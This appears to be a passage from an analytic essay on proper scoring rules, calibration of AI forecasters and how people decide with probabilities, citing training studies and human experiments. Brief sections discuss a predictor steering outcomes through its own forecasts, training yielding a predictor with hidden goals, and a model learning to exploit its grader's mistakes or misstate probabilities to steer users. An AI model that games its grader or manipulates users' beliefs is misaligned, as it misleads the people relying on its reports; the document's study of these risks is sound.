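The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. A separate program might query it for the probability of a run on the first bank if the system published 0.8. The predictor should output 0.725, so the program would try other numbers until it reached 0.7, which would remain correct once published. If several numbers passed this test, the program would choose between them by a rule that people could inspect. It would also withhold any answer if the predictor forecast that publishing it would raise the risk of serious harm too much.

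Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior doesn't favor any one of several futures that are interchangeable given the prior and the past. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast sets the chance that the number goes up, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast within those limits is correct, so a predictor could steer the number without being inaccurate. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

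Their main theorem concerns predictors that are not yet ideal. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

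The theorem doesn't establish that R or C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which random errors would rarely do. They expect C to be limited because nothing in training rewards such coordination. But errors in neural networks are often related, and one mistaken generalisation could lower many estimates of harm at once. The safety case therefore depends largely on how training works in practice, which the paper does not test.

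Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that it would get no reward for doing so, because its records are fixed. They use the rarity argument to answer the concern that training might by chance produce a system with hidden goals. They acknowledge that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that it would be hard to verify from a system's answers that its training had been neutral in the required sense.

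The proposal also requires that the prior beliefs include a correct model of the world as one possibility, and that nobody chose the records to steer the predictor. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for separating observations from claims. Their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

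A predictor trained this way would gain nothing by understating surgery's chance of success, but its records might still lead it to estimate 0.20 instead of 0.50. The clinic would then give everyone physiotherapy, so later records would contain no operations that could correct the mistake.

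## What happens when language models are trained on proper scores?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer and gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no incentive to report its confidence accurately. If its best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, giving that answer earns 0.3 on average, while answering "I don't know" earns 0. The reward is the same whether the model states 30 or 100 per cent confidence. It also discourages a model from giving each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. If two answers have chances of 70 and 30 per cent, a model that gives them in those proportions is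 right 58 per cent of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 70 per cent of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on small models that choose from a list of options, predicts that models trained with this reward will be overconfident.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

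y − (q − y)² = 2qy − q²

The two sides are equal because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. This is the same score that rewarded an adviser for naming the better treatment and honestly stating its chance of success. An answer with a chance p of being right scores p² on average if the model reports p as its confidence, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with its true confidence. It still has no reason to refuse to answer, because "I don't know" with a confidence of zero scores nothing, while an honest guess with a 0.3 chance of being right scores 0.09 on average. But the user now sees the 30 per cent confidence and can decide whether to act on the answer.

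Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from about two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

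| | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model had the same calibration error and Brier score as if it had claimed certainty every time. Training with the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and barely affected accuracy. It was less effective at teaching the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating 62 per cent confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.24, not much worse than the 0.21 the model achieved. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

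Developers can also train only the model's stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer, measures how likely it is to state each confidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and adjusts it directly to lower the expected Brier score. Across five datasets, this reduced average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

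### Why the logarithmic penalty fails here

If the penalty is logarithmic instead, an honest answer earns an average of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative when p is below about 0.65. The model would then score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which earns zero.

| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward, Brier penalty | Honest reward, logarithmic penalty |
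|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

An adviser paid this way would recommend the useless treatment over surgery, which has a 0.50 chance of success.

To prevent this, the bonus for being right has to outweigh the extra penalty a right answer can incur over a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q. This is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Damani and colleagues note that other bounded proper scores work if the bonus is large enough. Many developers keep stated probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the extra logarithmic penalty to 6.9, so a bonus of 7 would be enough.

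### Training on real events

The logarithmic score doesn't cause this problem when the developer chooses the question, because the model can't switch to one whose answer is more certain. The frost example works this way, and several groups have trained models to forecast real events in the same way.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. The training data were 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with news headlines from before each forecast date, and 100,000 questions generated by a program. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time and probably much larger, scored 0.202. The market's prices were much more accurate, scoring 0.151.

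Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the larger Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27 per cent and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Part of this gain was possible because the untrained model forecast poorly. Its Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50 per cent. On 500 automatically generated questions, the improvement was 19 per cent.

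Both of these models were given their evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news itself and forecast 1,028 events, most of them on several dates. Its Brier score, which here adds up the errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. To find the source of the gain, they gave several models the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found. Training had mostly taught the model to turn evidence into probabilities. With the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while the trained version's choice of articles improved every model's score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

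In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters spent eight days searching the web, forecasting events due the next day, and learning from the results. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. But the models could look up betting odds, so they may have learned partly to find other people's forecasts. In a five-day check, the system failed to find the results of 36 per cent of questions by the following evening, and it discarded such questions. This biases the forecasts unless "yes" and "no" results go missing equally often, as with the unrecorded mild nights in the earlier example.

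The choice of scoring rule matters too, although every proper rule favours the same honest report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B with five rules on the same 7,076 questions. The versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores performed almost equally well, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. The weakest version, at 0.1731, was trained on a rule that puts nearly all its weight on action thresholds near 0.5. Most of the events were unlikely, and this rule hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.05 from one of 0.15.

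| Model trained | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market prices: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, untrained: 0.211 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 from news | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always saying 28.5%: 0.204 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 230 events (scale of 0 to 2) | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

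If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average saving is half the improvement in the Brier score. The gain for GPT-OSS-120B would therefore save them an average of about 1% of the amount at stake.

### How good are AI forecasts now?

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as expert humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

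The superforecasters last made forecasts for this benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that old forecasts are no substitute for having superforecasters compete against those systems now.

Metaculus runs a comparison without this weakness: professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The top four individuals in summer 2026 were still human. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August in a separate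 Metaculus contest open to the public.

Proper-score training explains only part of the accuracy of forecasting systems. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

### Learning from a single sampled answer

In all these experiments, the developer eventually learns the right answer. In other settings, the developer learns only whether the model's answer was right. For example, if an office uses a model to send each letter to one of several departments, a misdirected letter comes back, but the office may never learn where it should have gone.

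A simple reward still trains honest probabilities in this case. Suppose the model gives answer a the probability pₐ, and draws its answer at random using these probabilities. Let cₐ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be cₐ − pₐ. A standard training method called REINFORCE then changes the model's internal settings in proportion to the reward times ∇ln pₐ, where ∇ is the direction that increases a quantity fastest. Averaged over the answers the model might draw, the change is

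Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ(pₐ − cₐ)²

The first step uses pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. The final sum is the Brier score summed over all the answers, so the average update is the same as if the developer had known the right answer and trained the model on half the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* gives this derivation and credits the observation to the creator of the open-source project eve-rlcd.

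The method works for the same reason as the clinic's random choice of treatments. Since ∇ln pₐ is ∇pₐ divided by pₐ, the update gives more weight to answers that the model rarely draws. It also has a similar drawback. A model that gives two departments probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 must send 30 per cent of such letters to the less likely one. If those probabilities are right, 42 per cent of the letters go to the wrong department, compared with 30 per cent if the model always chose the likelier one.

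The reward has the same form as y − q, the score that let an adviser gain by predicting poor results for their own patients, but here the model can't understate an answer's chance without also giving that answer less often. The training program must also treat the pₐ in the reward as a fixed number. If it maximised the average reward with pₐ free to change, a model that should assign two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would end up assigning them 0.6 and 0.4.

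The identity holds only when exactly one answer is right. The probabilities of drawing each answer must add up to 1, but the chances that different treatments will work need not, since a patient might recover with either treatment or with neither. Suppose surgery has a 0.50 chance of working and physiotherapy 0.25. If a developer trained a model this way on the two treatments, its probabilities of drawing them would settle at 0.625 and 0.375. Each is 0.125 higher than the treatment's chance of working, because that is the only way to keep the gap between the two numbers and make them add up to 1.

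When several answers can be right, the model needs to state a separate confidence for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model list several possible diagnoses with a confidence for each, and scored each confidence separately. They required the confidences to sum to at most 1 only when a question had a single right answer.

### Drifting towards 0 and 100 per cent

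A training method can undo the incentive that a proper score provides. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, samples several responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the model's four sampled forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the average training signal for each forecast under the Brier score. A positive signal makes the model more likely to give that forecast in future.

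| Forecast | Average subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Subtracting the average score leaves 0.7 as the best forecast, but dividing by the standard deviation makes 0.9 the best and slightly discourages the honest 0.7. The four Brier scores are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't. The division stretches small differences and shrinks large ones, so a forecast of 0.9 no longer loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The reward then behaves much like absolute error, which favours claiming certainty.

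The standard training method takes the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for that question, then divides it by the standard deviation of those rewards. When Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model this way, 39 per cent of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, only 8 per cent were, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalising such text reduced the problem.

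Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two outcomes, though it doesn't always make them more extreme. When they trained the same model with and without it, the division steadily worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The model's top choice was right about as often either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Leaked outcomes

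A proper score rewards a model for using any information that predicts the outcome, including information it shouldn't have. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks in the evidence, such as an article published after the forecast date, from outcomes the model already saw in its original training data. If either kind of leak is common during training, the model can learn to make confident forecasts it can't justify when the outcome is unknown.

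Answers can leak in subtle ways. Suppose that in June a developer collects questions about whether something will happen by December, and keeps only those with a known answer. Most of the answers will be "yes", because an event that has not happened by June still could. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their 14-billion-parameter model only on questions originally due to close before they assembled the data. They also set every test forecast date after the last training question was resolved, and used another AI model to look for articles that gave away the answer.

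Many claims that AI beats expert forecasters are based on tests that use past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, gives as one reason to doubt them that information about the outcomes can leak to the models. The Metaculus comparison avoids this leakage by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

### Reasoning that fits one result

Each event has only one outcome, and that outcome can reward bad reasoning. If an event with a 0.3 chance happens, a response with a forecast of 0.9 gets a higher reward than one with a forecast of 0.3. Training then reinforces the whole chain of reasoning that led to 0.9, however poor it was.

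Proper scores should favor good reasoning over faulty reasoning, but only after many independent events. It takes about 84 events to distinguish an adviser who correctly says 0.7 from one who says 0.9, and a model might use a faulty argument on only a few of its training questions. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the model could learn the outcomes on a second pass. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed each question to their 14-billion-parameter model only once.

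Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial check. Xu and colleagues point out that a coherent explanation may not support the conclusion that follows it, and that this is especially hard to spot before anyone knows the outcome.

### Predicting the grader

A model trained on a proper score learns to predict outcomes as the scorer records them. In *Future-as-Label*, a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. Turtel and colleagues argue that Gemini's mistakes only add noise, because it never saw the forecasts and so the forecasting model couldn't influence its decisions.

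This rules out influence, but the grader's mistakes may still be predictable. Suppose the grader misses one in five of the events that happen, because the news barely covered them. For an obscure event with a true probability of 0.5, a forecast of 0.4 gets the best expected score. The model then tells users 0.4 instead of 0.5, and checking its calibration with the same grader won't reveal the error.

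A capable model might learn a general habit of using what it knows about the grader's mistakes, even when the user wants the truth.

### Forecasting the results of advice

None of these experiments tests whether a model can give calibrated forecasts of the outcomes of its own recommendations. The forecasting studies use questions about elections, prices and other events that the model's answer is very unlikely to affect. Damani and colleagues come closest, because their model chooses an answer and states the chance that it is right, but the correct answer to a trivia question doesn't depend on what the model says. A developer could use the same reward for treatments, with y recording whether the patient recovered after following the advice. The developer would need to see only the result of the recommended treatment, but would have to wait for it, and some patients would receive bad advice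 during training.

Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute was working on a new test.

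Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing an action if, as in the earlier example, fit patients are more likely than frail ones to have surgery. Alexander suggests asking an AI for many forecasts, each specifying more of the circumstances, which would be tedious for a person. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

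Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to test this kind of causal forecast. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. They can therefore see the outcome of the action not taken, which isn't possible with a patient in a clinic.

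## Do people decide better with probabilities than with a recommendation?

Even an honest and accurate forecast leaves the user to work out what to do. A grower who hears that the chance of frost is 0.3 has to compare it with a threshold for acting, and may never have thought about one. Researchers have tested how well people decide when they see a probability, a recommendation or both, and the results are mixed. In a weather experiment, people largely ignored good advice, but numerical probabilities helped them. Loan specialists did better with a simple signal than with a probability, but only when the designers had chosen the right threshold for the signal.

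### Salting the roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night the manager could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or pay nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17 per cent). LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in full.

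All 304 participants in the first experiment saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some saw only that, while others also saw the probability of freezing, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice from a program that applied the 17 per cent rule. LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, because the money participants had left at the end depended partly on luck. The "extra cost" in the table is the regret, which is the decision's expected cost minus the lowest possible expected cost.

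| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost per night | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when it was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |

Among the 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first, those shown a probability or a frequency did significantly better than those shown only the temperature. The frequency group also did better than the advice group, but that difference was barely significant, and the difference between the probability and advice groups was not significant. Among the 134 participants who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference.

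Anyone who always followed the advice would have had no regret, but the advice group ignored it on half of the nights when the chance was just above the threshold. LeClerc wondered whether they distrusted the advice because nobody had explained the rule behind it. In a second experiment with 169 participants, some read how the program calculated its advice and others read why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly lowered their expected costs.

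In a third experiment, with 178 participants, two groups saw the advice together with a probability or a frequency. Their expected costs averaged $1,034 and $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination is valuable, but the probability may account for nearly all of the savings. No group in this experiment saw the probability alone, and advice alone had saved only $12 a night in the second experiment.

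### What participants need to know

An experiment can measure people's mistakes only if they could have worked out the best action. To do that, they need to know how the researcher will score their choices, and either the probability or enough information to calculate it. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best action in at least one condition.

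With that information, a researcher can ask where a decision went wrong. A grower might misjudge how common frost is, misread the forecast, combine the two badly, or reach the right probability and still choose the wrong action.

The road-salting participants who saw a probability had the information they needed, but many seem to have failed to work out when to salt. Those who described a probability threshold put it at 31 per cent on average, far above the 17 per cent at which salting became worthwhile. Only 2 of the 155 people who saw a probability or a frequency mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. The people who saw only the temperature had to guess the chance of freezing, so their extra costs partly reflect missing information.

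Participants in this experiment earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount that salting every night would have left them. Someone who had fallen below that level had nothing more to lose by gambling. Many participants had run out of money by the last month, so LeClerc left that month out of the main comparison. Some of the apparent recklessness may still have been a sensible response to the payment rule, although the rule was the same for every group.

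### Nausea after surgery

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two formats of the same risk model, both used by doctors at a hospital in Utrecht. The model predicts whether a patient will feel sick or vomit after an operation. The researchers first randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated over 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's risk on screen or to work as usual. Those who saw the risk gave more preventive drugs, but 41 per cent of their patients felt sick or vomited, compared with 43 per cent of the other group's patients, a difference that chance could explain.

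The researchers then tried showing the risk together with a recommended treatment. In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues compared patients treated this way with earlier patients who received usual care, 1,483 in all. The odds of sickness were 40 per cent lower than under usual care, and 55 per cent lower among high-risk patients.

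Both studies compared their results with usual care, and sickness clearly fell only when doctors saw a recommendation as well as the risk. But the later study was not randomised, and 34 of its 42 anaesthetists had been in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have made them more willing to prescribe. Less sickness also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since the drugs have costs and side effects. Whoever wrote the recommendations had to decide how much sickness would justify another drug.

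Kappen and colleagues suggest several reasons why doctors find a bare probability hard to use. They have to weigh it against everything else they know about the patient, they often decide by intuition, and nausea may not be their main concern. Sometimes doctors barely change their recommendations after seeing a probability. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, doctors read about patients and then saw a model's estimate of each patient's risk of dying. After seeing the estimates, they changed 1.3 per cent of their recommendations about advance care planning and 0.7 per cent of those about palliative care.

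### Loans and sepsis

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran an experiment that meets Hullman and colleagues' standard well. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny 50 real applications each, paying them 10 cents per correct decision. The specialists knew what share of applicants repaid and how well the AI performed. They saw ten applications in each of five formats, in random order.

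| Shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI's score was above 50 | 74% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Nothing | 68% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 per cent of the time, and always following the AI's signal at 50 would have been right 82 per cent. After adjusting for which applications people saw, that signal's advantage over the probability shrinks from 4 points to 3 but remains significant.

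Dreyfuss and Hoong also asked the specialists for their own probability of repayment, and most approved loans when it was above 50 per cent, as the payments implied they should. Their mistakes came mainly from giving their own reading of the application too much weight against the AI's, which would explain why they did better with less information. A specialist who learns only that the AI's score is above 50 can't tell 51 from 99, and so is more likely to go along with it than one who sees a score of 51.

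The loan specialists had an easy threshold of 50 per cent, so the hard part for them was forming the probability. The road-salting participants already had the right probability but had to find an unfamiliar threshold of 17 per cent.

The signal worked because Dreyfuss and Hoong had set the payments and so knew the right threshold. With the threshold at 30 or 70, the signal did no better than no AI. A designer who serves growers with different costs can't choose one threshold that suits them all.

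The specialists' own judgment also added nothing to the AI's prediction, so deferring to it was always wise. Deferring is not always wise when the adviser is often wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested three kinds of AI advice on doctors. Those who saw a recommended treatment made the optimal choice 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw options to avoid. But always following the recommended treatment would have been optimal only 31.8 per cent of the time, so these doctors must often have been right to overrule it. None of the three kinds of advice led to decisions significantly different from those made without AI.

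### When the honest number isn't the most useful one

If people misread probabilities in a predictable way, an adviser could help them by misstating the probability. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives the example of a loan manager who treats a 0.8 chance of repayment as if it were 0.67. An algorithm that has learned this habit can show 0.94, which the manager will treat as 0.8.

A proper score penalises saying 0.94 when the true chance is 0.8; the expected Brier score worsens by about 0.02. The false number would also mislead a colleague who reads probabilities correctly and should approve only above 0.9. Dreyfuss and Hoong's signal withholds detail but is true, so it avoids this problem.

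*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a similar conflict in teaching. 300 novices judged the probability that images showed cancerous blood cells, practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time, and then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the rest saw only yes-or-no answers.

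Only the group that saw the overcautious numbers became better calibrated. The part of their Brier score that measures calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups made similarly small gains in accuracy, so the overcautious display seems mainly to have taught people to claim less certainty. The test measured people's unaided forecasts, so it doesn't show that someone deciding with the AI's help should see overcautious numbers.

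When a recommendation comes without a number, the user can't tell how strong the evidence behind it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, suggests that people may not treat a verbal recommendation from an opaque algorithm as evidence of any definite strength.

### Advice that shows its working

An adviser can give both a probability and a recommendation. It can ask how much each outcome matters to the user, calculate the best action, and show the probability and values it used. The sprinkler grower, who can protect a crop worth 100 for 20, might read: "I recommend protecting the crop. The chance of frost is 0.3, so leaving the crop unprotected would cost you 30 on average, and protecting it costs 20. This advice holds as long as protection costs less than 30."

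The last sentence helps a grower who isn't sure of the cost, because the advice is the same whether the true figure is 12 or 28. The grower with heaters, who pays 50, would be told to leave the crop unprotected and that this advice holds for any cost above 30. The adviser only needs to ask whether a grower's cost is above or below 30, which is easier to answer than a request for an exact figure. Similarly, a patient choosing between surgery and physiotherapy could say whether avoiding the operation is worth a chance of recovery that is 25 percentage points lower.

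The adviser can give a range for the loss too. If protection costs 20, the grower should protect any crop worth more than about 67. But each range assumes that the other figure is right. Suppose protection costs 25 and the crop is worth 80. Both figures are within their ranges, but leaving the crop unprotected has an expected cost of 24, slightly less than the cost of protecting it.

*The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes a trial of two decision aids for women choosing how to give birth after a caesarean. One was a computerised decision analysis, which combines the probabilities of different results with the woman's own ratings of them. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making in women*, a review of such trials, reports that this aid lowered women's scores for uncertainty and conflict about the decision by about 4 points on a 100-point scale.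 That is a small benefit, and feeling surer of a choice doesn't necessarily mean that it matches one's values.

### Can people say what they value?

The calculation needs accurate values, and people seem to be poor at stating a threshold even when simple arithmetic would give it to them. The road-salting participants put theirs at about 30 per cent when the costs implied 17 per cent. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the loan specialists at what score they would like the AI to signal. Many chose a score above 50, although the payments implied 50 and most specialists used 50 in their own decisions.

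An adviser should therefore ask for costs and losses where it can, and calculate the threshold itself. A grower whose threshold is 0.2 but who guesses it is 0.31 will leave the crop unprotected when the chance of frost is 0.3, at a regret of 10. But the grower can probably find the cost of running the sprinklers on a bill.

In the salting and loan experiments, researchers could recognise a wrong threshold because they had set the payments themselves, but they have no such benchmark for a patient's feelings, such as dread of an operation. If a patient's answers conflict when the question is reworded, at least one is unreliable, but consistent answers could still be wrong. Inferring values from choices leaves a similar doubt. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* estimated thresholds from doctors' advice on simulated patients with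 high eye pressure. The most common thresholds were close to those that experts suggest, but thresholds varied widely between doctors. That variation may reflect both real differences in values and error.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't catch any of these errors. Suppose the sprinkler grower reports a cost of 35 instead of 20 by including wages that the farm would pay anyway. The recommendation is then to leave the crop, at a regret of 10. The adviser's Brier score is the same as it would have been with the right cost.
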